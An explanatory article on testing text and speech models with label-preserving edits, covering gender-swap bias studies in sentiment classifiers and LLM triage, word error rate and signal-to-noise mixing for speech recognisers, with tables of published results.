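# How Pronoun Swaps and Background Noise Change the Outputs of Text and Speech Models

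## What is a small input edit, and when should it leave the output alone?

Text and speech models are programs that learn from large collections of examples how to turn an input into an output, such as a hotel review into a sentiment score or a recording into a transcript. One way to test such a model is to make a small change to the input that should not affect the answer, then run the model again. If the output changes, either the model relies on something irrelevant to the task or its output is unstable in general.

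A sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is, should score "He said the hotel was spotless" and "She said the hotel was spotless" alike, because the praise is the same in both. Similarly, suppose a person is recorded telling a voice assistant "do not turn off the heating" in a quiet kitchen, and café noise is added to a copy of the recording. A speech recogniser, which converts speech to text, should output those six words for both recordings, because the speaker said the same thing in each.

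Both changes are small edits, meaning changes to an input that leave the correct output the same, however many words they alter. Removing "not" from the command takes out only three letters, but it isn't a small edit because it reverses what the assistant should do. Switching a patient's gender throughout a page of medical notes may alter twenty words without changing the right treatment, which would make it a small edit. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) makes the same distinction between label-preserving edits, such as a paraphrase or a change of formatting, and label-changing edits, such as a negation. A test for bias uses label-preserving edits that change only a protected attribute, such as gender or race.

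A model is invariant to a small edit if its output stays the same after the edit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for testing language software that is based partly on this property. In one of its invariance tests, a tweet to an airline about flying to Cuba becomes a tweet about flying to Canada, and the predicted sentiment should not change. The method also includes directional tests, in which the tester knows which way the output should change. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither kind of test requires hand-labeled tweets, because the tester only has to know how the two outputs should relate. However, invariance is useful only alongside accuracy, since a classifier that calls every review positive passes every invariance test.

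### Building a pair

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the attribute under test. Changing gender takes more than replacing one word. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of language models' medical triage advice, uses a language model to swap pronouns, phrases such as "52-year-old male" and nouns such as "mother" and "husband". The model is told to keep all other medical content as written. In one case, a 66-year-old man becomes short of breath the night after a hip replacement. The swapped version describes a woman with the same history of lung disease and heart failure and the same breathing rate of 24.

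First names make gender swaps harder to interpret. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes the patient's gender and first name together in its main test, so either could be responsible if the output changes. A narrower version changes only the gender, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male". This rules out a name change as the cause, but it gives a man a name that usually belongs to a woman, which is itself an odd input.

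Researchers also need to read each pair, before counting anything, to check that the right answer survives the edit. Ribeiro and colleagues give the question "If Joshua and Chloe were alone, do you think he would reject her?" and its counterpart with "she would reject him". A program that looks for duplicate questions should treat those two as different, so this pronoun swap changes the label. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) replaced pronouns with the names of well-known people. They concede that names can carry their own meaning, and that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cautions that edits assumed to preserve the label may in fact change it, or may leave human raters disagreeing about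 it.

### Score shifts and flips

Most classifiers compute a number and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a sentiment model gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and labels it positive if the score is at least 0.5. An edit can then change the score alone or both the score and the label.

The score shift is the score of the edited input minus the score of the original. *BIAS-ID* (2026) defines it this way for detectors of AI-generated images, and notes that subtracting cancels out whatever affects both versions equally. For a pronoun test, it makes sense to always subtract in the same direction, such as the score for "she" minus the score for "he", whichever pronoun was in the original text. Otherwise a consistent lean towards one gender can disappear in the average.

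A flip is a change in the final label, decision or answer between the two versions. A small shift in score can cause a flip when a larger one doesn't, as two invented pairs show. In the first, the "he" sentence scores 0.80 and the "she" sentence 0.75, a shift of −0.05, and both stay positive. In the second, the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of only −0.02, but it crosses the threshold and the label changes from positive to negative.

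Prabhakaran and colleagues stress that the threshold determines which pairs flip. If it moves from 0.5 to 0.77, the first pair flips and the second does not, even though the model is unchanged.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the output flips:

flip rate = number of pairs whose outputs differ / number of pairs

In *Compared to What?*, a paper on measuring the effect of changing one factor in a prompt, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call the flip rate intuitive but coarse. It misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the model's output has changed. Score shifts capture that change, but they can cancel out when averaged. If one pair moves by +0.10 and another by −0.10, the mean shift is zero. Researchers therefore also report the mean of the absolute shifts or some other measure of spread. Prabhakaran and colleagues, for instance, use the range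 of scores that one sentence receives when different names are put into it.

Accuracy can hide flips in the same way. If the swap turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right in 100 pairs, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is 10%.

Published figures on changed labels do not always have the same denominator, so they cannot always be compared directly. A flip rate divides the number of sentences whose label changed by the number of sentences tested. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which divides the same count by the number of sentences labelled toxic before the edit, after it, or both. Suppose a model flags 10 sentences out of 100 before the edit and 10 after it, with 8 in common. Four labels changed, so the flip rate is 4/100, or 4%. The Jaccard distance is 4/12, or about 33%, because it leaves out the 88 sentences that the model never flagged.

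### Counting errors in a transcript

A transcript is a string of words, so a single label will not do, and the usual measure is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the recogniser's text with the words the speaker actually said, in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three sorts of error. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is a word that the speaker never said. With S, D and I for those counts and N for the number of words spoken:

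WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the recogniser transcribes "do not turn off the heating" as "do turn off the heating", it has deleted one of six words. The word error rate (WER) is 1/6, about 17%, and the command now means the opposite. If it transcribes the command as "do not turn off that heating" instead, it has substituted one word, so the WER is still 1/6, but the error is harmless.

This limitation comes from WER's formula. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that WER treats every error as equally important, and counts the resulting simplicity as the metric's main advantage. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival metric, describes WER as indifferent to meaning. In its example, "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty", a one-word error that gives the traveller the wrong departure time. *Beyond WER* (Jiang,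 Guo and colleagues, 2026), which studies software that writes up doctors' consultations, gives the case of a patient who says he does not see a larger circular rash. If the transcript omits "don't", the note records a rash that the patient denied having.

WER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions. If a recogniser adds five words to a correct three-word command, the WER is 5/3, or 167%. WER also depends on how the text is prepared before scoring. In *ASR Under Noise*, Pranida, Airlangga and colleagues (2025) count word errors once with capital letters and once without, because "Heating" for "heating" counts as a substitution when capitals are kept.

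The overall error rate also depends on how recordings are combined. Jiang and colleagues divide the total errors across all their dialogues by the total words. By this method, a 10-word recording with 5 errors and a 990-word recording with 10 errors have a combined error rate of 1.5%. Averaging their separate rates would give about 25.5%.

### Mixing noise into speech

To test a recogniser in noise, researchers usually take a clean recording and add noise at a chosen level, so they can compare the same voice and words with and without the noise. Jiang and colleagues also keep the language model that reads the transcripts, its instructions and its settings fixed, so that any change in its conclusion can be traced to the sound. One of their measures is the share of dialogues in which the noisy version leads to the same triage level as the clean one, which equals one minus the flip rate.

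The level of the noise is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 log10(P_speech / P_noise)

Here P is power, the average of the squared values of the sound wave. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 10 dB ten times, and at 5 dB about three times. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at negative values the noise is stronger. Pranida and colleagues use levels from −20 to 20 dB in steps of 5 dB, plus the clean original.

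To hit a chosen SNR, one multiplies the noise by a factor α before adding it:

noisy recording = speech + α × noise

Multiplying a sound wave by α multiplies its power by α². The SNR of the mixture is therefore 10 log10(P_speech / (α² × P_noise)), and solving for α gives:

α = sqrt(P_speech / (P_noise × 10^(SNR/10)))

If the speech starts with four times the power of the noise and the target is 10 dB, α is sqrt(4/10), about 0.63. Multiplying the noise by α reduces its power to 0.4 of what it was, which gives the required ratio of 4/0.4 = 10. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026), which describes a workflow for simulating noisy surroundings, derives the same factor from root-mean-square amplitude (RMS), the square root of power: α = RMS(speech) / RMS(noise) × 10^(−SNR/20). The exponent divides by 20 instead of 10 because power is the square of amplitude.

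Pauses make it harder to set the signal-to-noise ratio accurately. If the speaker is silent for half of the recording, the average speech power over the whole file is half of what it is while the person is talking. A mixture labelled 10 dB is then at about 13 dB during speech, which makes the test easier than a true 10 dB test. To avoid this, *SURE-Tagger* (2026) computes the ratio only over stretches with active speech, and Jiang and colleagues scale their noise over the non-silent speech. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark for spoken search queries, trims silence only from the beginning and end, which is probably good enough for short queries.

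An SNR figure also does not specify the type of noise. Jiang and colleagues separate steady background sound, such as the hum of ventilation, from other people's speech. Both cover up parts of the patient's voice, but the recogniser may also transcribe other people's words as the patient's. Mixing noise into a recording also only simulates real conditions. Pranida and colleagues list conversational overlap and varied recording devices among the things their synthetic noise cannot fully capture.

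### Is either edit a distribution shift?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In covariate shift, the most common textbook form, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the rule that connects an input to its correct output, P(y | x), stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons.

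Background noise fits this description well if the training recordings did not contain it. Berkowitz observes in *Distribution Shift and Audio Data* that many speech datasets consist of close-up recordings made in ideal conditions, whereas real rooms add echo and noise. A recogniser trained on such data gets a new kind of input in the café. If its developers had included café noise in training, the same test would involve no shift, or only a shift in loudness.

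Swapping the pronoun in "She said the hotel was spotless" to "he" gives an equally ordinary sentence, and both pronouns are common in any large collection of English text. If a model scores the two sentences differently, unfamiliar input doesn't explain the difference.

A swap can still produce something unusual by joining familiar parts in a rare combination. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) mentions a well-known image dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water in training and against land in testing, so only the pairing is new. "Keisha, 59-year-old male" may be the textual equivalent, and so may a sentence about a midwife and his patients. To find out whether a particular swap creates a rare combination, one would have to count how often that combination appears in the training text.

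Where the combination is ordinary, the swap tests something other than unfamiliarity: which cues the model uses. A score that follows the pronoun suggests that the model may have picked up gender as a non-robust cue, a feature that helps prediction on the training data but misleads once its usual link to the answer breaks. (Neither edit involves a search for the change that does most damage; inputs from such a search are adversarial examples.)

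### Irrelevant change and lost evidence

By the definition above, adding noise is always a small edit, however loud the noise, because the speaker's words and the correct transcript stay the same. But loud noise can make the words impossible for anyone to make out, while a pronoun swap leaves the text readable. This difference affects how to interpret error rates in this field.

The pronoun swap leaves everything that bears on the sentiment intact, including the word "spotless." Since both versions have the same correct label, a flip means at least one of the two answers is wrong. A perfect classifier would have a flip rate of zero on well-made pairs.

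Loud noise has no such guarantee. Suppose a recording of "depart at fifteen" is so noisy that, among all recordings that sound like this one, the speaker said "fifteen" in 55% and "fifty" in the other 45%. The best possible guess is "fifteen", and it will be wrong 45% of the time. In general, the lowest error rate that anyone can reach on an input x is

1 − (the largest value of P(y | x) over all possible answers y)

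Covariate shift allows this. P(y | x) can stay fixed while the new inputs fall where it spreads probability over several answers. Training cannot get a recogniser below the minimum error rate this ambiguity sets on those recordings, and a human listener faces the same limit. Only further evidence helps. For example, someone who knows that no train leaves at fifty past the hour can do better, because the timetable rules out one of the answers.

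A pronoun flip rate and a WER in a café can't be compared directly because they have different targets. The sensible target for the swap is zero. For noise, it is the error rate of a careful listener hearing the same recording, and only errors beyond that count against the recogniser. At 20 dB, the listener would probably make almost no errors on clear speech. At −10 dB, the listener's errors may account for a good part of the recogniser's, and a recogniser that leaves a gap or asks the speaker to repeat the command would do better than one that outputs a confident guess.

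## What happens when gender words are swapped in a sentiment classifier's input?

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) reports the first gender-swap test on a large number of sentiment systems. The test was part of SemEval-2018 Task 1, a public competition in which research teams built programs to read a tweet and score the writer's anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer feels) from 0 to 1. Fifty teams entered at least one of these five tasks, making 219 submissions in total.

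Every team also had to run its finished system on a second set of sentences, the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote its 8,640 short English sentences to test whether scores depend on the gender or race of the person mentioned. The organisers told teams only that the set was of unknown origin and explained its purpose after the contest closed, so nobody could tune a system to pass.

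### Eleven templates

The sentences come from 11 templates with slots to fill. The first template is "PERSON feels EMOTION WORD", and these are its fillings:

| Slot | Fillings |
|---|---|
| PERSON: ten pairs of noun phrases | she / he; two pairs with "this": girl / boy and woman / man; seven pairs with "my": mother / father, mom / dad, daughter / son, sister / brother, aunt / uncle, girlfriend / boyfriend and wife / husband |
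| PERSON: forty first names | ten each for African American women (such as Latoya), African American men (Darnell), European American women (Katie) and European American men (Josh) |
| EMOTION WORD: five for each emotion | anger: angry, annoyed, enraged, furious, irritated; fear: anxious, discouraged, fearful, scared, terrified; joy: ecstatic, excited, glad, happy, relieved; sadness: depressed, devastated, disappointed, miserable, sad |

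Filling one template with sixty words or phrases for a person and twenty emotion words makes 1,200 sentences, such as "She feels angry" and "Josh feels sad". Six more templates also make 1,200 sentences each, though three of them use words that describe situations rather than feelings ("The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking"). The last four templates have no emotion word, as in "I saw this man in the market", and make 60 sentences each, for a total of 7 × 1,200 + 4 × 60 = 8,640.

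For the gender test, each "she" sentence has a "he" counterpart, and the other nine noun phrases are paired the same way. Names have no natural partner, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the average score over the female names with the average over the male names. Each combination of template and emotion word therefore produces 11 pairs of scores. There are 20 × 7 + 4 = 144 combinations, so each submission has 11 × 144 = 1,584 pairs.

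For each pair they took the difference Δ, the score for the female version minus the score for the male version. A paired t-test then compares the mean difference with how much the differences vary:

t = mean(Δ) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is 1,584. They ran 438 tests, one for gender and one for race on each of the 219 submissions. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 22 of the 438 tests would show bias by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and counted a bias as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

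### Most systems leaned, but not all the same way

About three quarters of the submissions on each of the four emotions, and 86% of those on valence, gave significantly higher scores to one gender. The last column of the table shows how many still did so on the neutral sentences alone.

| Task | Submissions | Higher for women | Higher for men | No significant lean | Significant on neutral sentences |
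|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 11 | 8 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

More systems rated sentences about women as angrier, more joyful and more positive than did the reverse, but the majority rated sentences about men higher on fear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this with the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The systems split almost evenly on sadness. On every task, a sizeable minority of systems leaned against the majority, so the results don't point to one bias shared by all the systems.

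The shifts were mostly small. Kiritchenko and Mohammad separated the pairs in which the female version scored higher from those in which it scored lower, and averaged the differences in each group. Among systems that scored one gender significantly higher, neither average exceeded 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. The largest difference for a single pair in any submission was 0.34. In one valence system, the most positive and most negative differences were 0.57 apart, more than half the scale.

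These averages also show that a system without a significant lean can still change its scores when the gender words are swapped. On anger, scores from the systems in that group differed by an average of 0.042 when the female version scored higher and 0.043 when it scored lower. For the systems that tended to score the female version higher, the figures were 0.019 and 0.014. Fear, joy and sadness follow the same pattern, but valence does not. Many of the systems without a significant lean therefore reacted more to the swap than those with one, but their changes went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of them also did badly on the real tweets.

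The most accurate systems tended to have smaller spreads, and so did some of the least accurate. Those inaccurate systems probably had small spreads because they barely responded to their input, including the pronouns.

### Neutral sentences and a word-count baseline

Only 29 of the 219 systems showed a significant lean on the four neutral templates, compared with 167 on the full corpus. Much of that drop occurs because the neutral templates provide only 44 pairs per system, which makes a lean of the same size harder to detect.

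Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that the average shifts tend to be larger on these sentences, and conclude that gender words may matter more where no emotion word is present. The evidence for this is weak, though it is plausible that a system with no other cues might put more weight on "this man". Averaged over all submissions, the upward shift on anger barely changes, from 0.023 on the full corpus to 0.024 on the neutral sentences. On valence it rises from 0.020 to 0.025. The increase looks bigger among the systems with a significant lean, but with only 44 pairs, a system needs a larger shift to be included in that group.

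It is harder to say why the scores moved, because most entries combined neural representations of whole sentences, dictionaries of emotional words, and models that other groups had trained on other text. The organisers' own baseline is more informative. It was a support vector machine, a standard learning method from before the neural era, trained only on the contest's training tweets. Its only input was which words occurred in each tweet.

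This baseline's scores also changed with gender, with spreads between 0.09 and 0.2. It tended to score sentences about men higher on anger, fear and sadness, and sentences about women higher on valence. Since it learned only from the training tweets, some gender words must have appeared more often in tweets with particular emotion scores. The organisers collected those tweets in a common way, by searching Twitter for emotion words and having people rate the results. Other datasets made this way may well have the same problem.

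The training tweets do not fully explain the bias, however. The baseline favoured men on anger, whereas 21 of the 34 submissions with a significant lean favoured women. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that the choice of method and extra resources can amplify, hide or reverse a bias in the training data. They left the task of separating these effects to later work.

### What a significant lean amounts to

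With 1,584 pairs, a mean difference is significant at the corrected threshold if it exceeds roughly a tenth of the standard deviation. If a system's differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, for example, a mean of about 0.002 is enough. So although most systems leaned toward one gender, most of those leans could be negligible in practice.

The test also treats the 1,584 sentence pairs as independent observations, but they aren't, because each pair of noun phrases appears in 144 of them. If a system scores "my mom" differently from "my dad", perhaps because of how people use "mom" on Twitter, the test counts that difference 144 times. The p-values are therefore good evidence about these particular phrases but weaker evidence about gender words in general.

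The systems produced scores, and nobody applied a threshold to them, so the experiment did not measure label flips. A shift of 0.03 can flip a label only if the original score lies within 0.03 of the cut-off, which may be true of very few texts. Rankings can change more easily. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention customer support software that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. In a queue sorted by anger score, even a 0.01 difference is enough to put one of two otherwise tied callers first.

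The test sentences could understate or overstate the effect of swapping gender words in real text. They are short and usually contain one gender word, whereas a real complaint about a doctor or a neighbour may contain a dozen, and the effects could add up. But the contest systems had learned to judge how the writer of a tweet feels, while many of the templates describe someone else's feelings, as in "My aunt feels miserable", and part of the change in scores may come from this mismatch.

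### Invariance tests as software testing

Ribeiro and colleagues turned the same idea into a routine check for developers. The invariance tests in their method, CheckList, are adapted from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown or hard to establish.

In CheckList, the tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities that a language program needs, such as handling negation, names or typing errors, and whose columns are types of test. Each cell records a failure rate. The criterion for invariance tests is deliberately lenient. A pair fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1, so the typical shifts in the Equity Evaluation Corpus would all pass.

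In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on tweets to airlines. Replacing one person's name with another, such as Sharon with Erin, caused failures on 2.4% of tweets for both Microsoft and RoBERTa, 6.6% for BERT, 9.1% for Amazon and 15.1% for Google.

But Sharon and Erin are both women's names, so these failures can't all be about gender. Google's service also failed on 10.2% of tweets when two neighbouring letters were swapped, and on 16.2% when one neutral word replaced another. Some of the apparent reaction to names may therefore be a reaction to any edit. For this reason, later researchers compare the effect of a swap with a paraphrase baseline, which is the output change caused by a harmless rewording of similar size.

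The clearest gender result in CheckList comes from a different task, reading comprehension, where answers can be checked against the passage, unlike sentiment scores. A version of BERT trained to answer questions about a passage received texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to identify the doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. For "secretary" the pattern reversed, with the model wrongly choosing the woman in 60.5% of cases and the man in 4.0%.

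All three commercial services correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues comment that this doesn't make the services fair, only "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". BERT failed them, labelling the sentence negative whenever the describing word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive whenever it was "Asian" or "straight".

The team behind Microsoft's service already tested it thoroughly, but the method still helped them. In a session of about five hours, they came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs that their existing benchmarks had missed.

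### Are template sentences a fair test?

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of controlled pairs, but people may never write the resulting sentences. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can distort a result. They tested sentiment classification with templates that name a person's race, such as "a {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". The models ranged from RoBERTa (125 million parameters) to Llama-2 (13 billion).

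The bias score for each racial group was the rate at which a model labelled positive or neutral sentences mentioning that group as negative, minus the average rate over all groups. On one of three sets of templates, most models made this mistake significantly more often for sentences containing "White" than for the average group. Taken at face value, these results show that the models were biased against white people, and on several tests about as much as against African Americans.

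Kohankhaki and colleagues instead offer a hypothesis based on markedness, a term from linguistics for the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American writers often say "a Black president" but seldom "a White president". A template that specifies whiteness is therefore an odd sentence, and that oddness may cause the model's errors. The pattern appeared both when the researchers trained the models further on labelled film reviews and when they only asked the models for a label, which suggests it comes from the text the models originally learned language from. Their experiments don't test the hypothesis directly against the alternatives.

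These experiments all concern race, but the paper notes that maleness is also an unstated default, since people write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. A test that compares "male CEO" with "female CEO" is therefore open to the same objection. The objection is weaker against the Equity Evaluation Corpus, because an English speaker who refers to a son or a husband has to use a word that reveals gender, and "he" is no more unusual than "she". I expect markedness to explain little of the difference for pronouns and family words.

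Blodgett and colleagues raised broader complaints about fairness benchmarks in 2021. According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, Blodgett's team examined four collections of test sentences about stereotypes, including two that rely on pronouns, WinoBias and Winogender. They found unclear definitions of what was being tested, sentence pairs that did not match properly and pairs that made no logical sense. The Equity Evaluation Corpus was not one of the four, and its simple sentences avoid some of these faults. But it shares their assumption that any difference between two outputs must be due to the attribute that changed, which Yang and colleagues single out.

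Some studies cited by Kohankhaki and colleagues avoid writing the attribute into the sentence. They take a writer's or patient's group from records or from the person's own statement, then compare error rates on genuine text. The sentences are natural but no longer come in matched pairs, so the groups may differ in what they wrote about as well as in who they are. Ribeiro and colleagues use templates for small, precise tests and edit real tweets for invariance tests, though editing the tweets requires rules that don't break the sentence.

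### Gender swaps with language models

Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rate a text instead of using a system like the 2018 entries. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (Kumar, Urlana and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 this way on the whole Equity Evaluation Corpus. The prompt asked for the intensity of the emotion in each sentence on a scale from 1 to 100. The table gives the average rating for sentences about women minus the average for sentences about men, following the sign convention of the 2018 study.

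| Model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | −3.48 | −0.80 | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +0.06 | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +1.23 | +1.55 | +1.21 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +1.95 | +3.33 | +0.88 | +1.75 |

Three of the four models rated women's emotions as stronger throughout, including fear, which most of the 2018 systems had rated as stronger in men. Llama's gap on fear, divided by 100, is about 0.03, so the shift persisted in a newer and much larger model. If anything, a gap of this size indicates a larger lean than it did in 2018, because upward and downward shifts offset each other in this average, while the earlier averages counted them separately.

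These results may not all hold up if the experiment is repeated. Kumar and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, so the same sentence could get a different score on a second run, and their table has no error margins. Llama's result on fear looks fairly solid, though, because women's sentences scored higher for nine of the ten fear words.

TinyLlama's result on anger looks like an accident. For the word "displeasing", its answers averaged 67 for men and 43 for women, and without that word the anger gap shrinks from 3.5 points to about 1.2. The same word produced a wider gap between European American and African American names, 80 against 44. Each gap, multiplied by the number of sentences involved, comes to about 2,100 extra points, so one or two answers far above 100 in sentences with European American men's names would explain both.

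Phi-3.5-mini came closest to invariance. The average for each of its 40 emotion words differed by less than two points between men and women, though individual pairs can differ by more.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) tests newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and asks them for a label instead of a score. The researchers changed the gender in photo captions and asked each model to name the person's emotion. They call a model unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to men and women, and they test this with a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. For the label "suffering", none of the six models showed a significant difference. GPT-5-mini was almost perfectly balanced (p = 0.92), while its predecessor GPT-4o-mini came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.07).

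Equal counts are a weaker standard than invariance. Suppose that changing "man" to "woman" adds the label "suffering" to 20 captions and removes it from 20 others. The totals for men and women are identical, so the test detects no difference, even though the model's output changed for 40 captions.

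## Do language models decide differently when a person's gender is swapped?

Hospitals are now trying out language models for decisions about people, such as how urgently a patient needs care. The input is a page of notes rather than the short template sentence that a sentiment system scores, so the gender swap is harder to make and its effect is harder to interpret.

### Swapping gender in real text

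A fixed list of replacements soon produces errors in English, because "her" has two male counterparts. "The nurse called her" becomes "the nurse called him", but "the nurse called her sister" becomes "the nurse called his sister". Names, titles and family words also indicate gender, as do "28F" in a Reddit post and the "Gender: Female" line in a hospital record.

Researchers therefore usually ask a language model to rewrite the whole text. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama-3-8B to swap the gender and change nothing else, but it did not always comply. The average number of sentences in their cancer texts fell from 5.92 to 5.68. Replacing words one for one would have left that number unchanged, so the model must have changed something else, if only punctuation.

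A rewrite can also fail to change the gender. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite stories about personal conflicts. In a manual check of 50 rewrites, the other person in the story always had the intended gender, but the narrator did in only 92%. Narrators are probably harder to swap because they call themselves "I", which has no gender. When a swap fails, the narrator has the same gender in both versions, so the test underestimates how much gender affects the model's output.

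Mentions of other people also make it hard to change only the patient's gender. In one MedPerturb case, a woman with bowel cancer writes that she nearly fainted and her husband caught her. In the swapped version, a man writes that his wife caught him, so two people have changed gender. Keeping the husband would change only the patient's gender, but it would also turn a different-sex couple into a same-sex one. *Sense and Sensitivity* swaps family words throughout the text, so a mother's illness in the family history could become a father's.

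First names can suggest race as well as gender. *EQUITRIAGE* uses hospital records that contain no names, so its researchers made up names using lists sorted by gender and race. To swap a patient's gender, they chose a name of the other gender from the same racial group. Otherwise, "Keisha" might have been replaced with a name typical of white men, and the test would have changed both race and gender.

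### When gender should change the answer

Some medical conditions occur in only one sex, so swapping a patient's gender can create an impossible case, such as a man with a pregnancy complication. A model that answers differently in such a case is not making a mistake. *EQUITRIAGE* left out 4,577 visits for pregnancy and childbirth before sampling its cases, then set aside 22 of the 9,368 sampled cases because they involved conditions such as ovarian or prostate complaints.

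*Sense and Sensitivity* screens its cases with a long list of keywords instead. The list includes obvious terms such as "uterus" and "testicular cancer", but also "period", "ultrasound" and "thyroid", so it would probably reject a case about a man whose cough lasted "for a period of three weeks". Only 59 of the benchmark's 100 cancer cases have a gender-swapped version, presumably in large part because the list also contains "breast", "prostate" and "lumpectomy".

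Keyword filters do not catch cases where gender only changes how likely a disease is. Suppose that, among patients of a certain age with a certain kind of chest pain, 3% of the men and 1% of the women are having a heart attack. If a hospital prioritizes patients whose risk is above 2%, it should see a man from this group before a woman, even though nothing in their notes is specific to one sex. These numbers are invented, but many diseases are more common in one sex.

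A flip in a medical test is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than a flip in a sentiment test. It shows that the model used gender, but someone still has to judge whether it should have. One way to judge this is to give doctors the same two versions, as two of the studies below do.

### How often triage decisions flip

*EQUITRIAGE* has 9,346 pairs, more than any other medical study here. The pairs are built from emergency visits to a single Boston hospital. Each text lists a name, age and gender, the main complaint, vital signs, medical history and medications. The model assigns a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), and any change of level counts as a flip.

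The study gives each model's flip rate and the ratio between the two directions of flip. A ratio of 2 means the model judged the woman's version less urgent twice as often as it judged the man's version less urgent. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
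| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 (1.90–2.44) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 (1.19–1.52) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 (0.98–1.27) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 (0.82–1.03) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |

Two of the five models rate women as less urgent more often than they do men, two show no clear direction, and one leans slightly the other way. Flip rate is a poor guide to direction. Nemotron flips nearly four times as often as Gemini, but both have a net lean of about 1.7 or 1.8 percentage points, in opposite directions. None of the five was among the strongest models available in October 2026.

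The researchers decided in advance to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance. All five models exceeded that rate, so the researchers concluded that all five are sensitive to gender. But their data suggest that chance alone produces a flip rate well above 5% in some models. In a "blind" condition, they removed the patient's name, age and gender and changed any remaining pronouns to "they". The two texts in a pair should then be identical or nearly identical, so any remaining flips come from a model answering the same question differently the second time.

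Gemini flipped on 0.5% of these blinded pairs, GPT-4.1-Nano on 4.8%, DeepSeek on 11.9%, Mistral on 13.5% and Nemotron on 63.5%. For the last three, the flip rate was no higher, or barely higher, when gender was visible. Removing the patient's age may make a model less certain, so the blind condition does not measure exactly how often answers flip by chance. Still, it gives little reason to attribute most of these models' flips to gender. Only Gemini had a direct repeat test, in which its answer changed on two of 499 cases.

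DeepSeek's lean is much better evidence of a gender effect than its flip rate. If its answers changed at random, they would move up about as often as down, for a ratio near 1. The ratio was 2.15 with gender visible and 1.00 in the blind condition. So gender, or the name that came with it, pushes DeepSeek's answers in one direction, even though most of its flips probably have another cause.

### Chest pain, age and real differences in risk

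The models' tendency to rate the woman as less urgent was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. For psychiatric complaints, where the researchers had also expected a large gap, the ratios were only 1.45 and 1.20.

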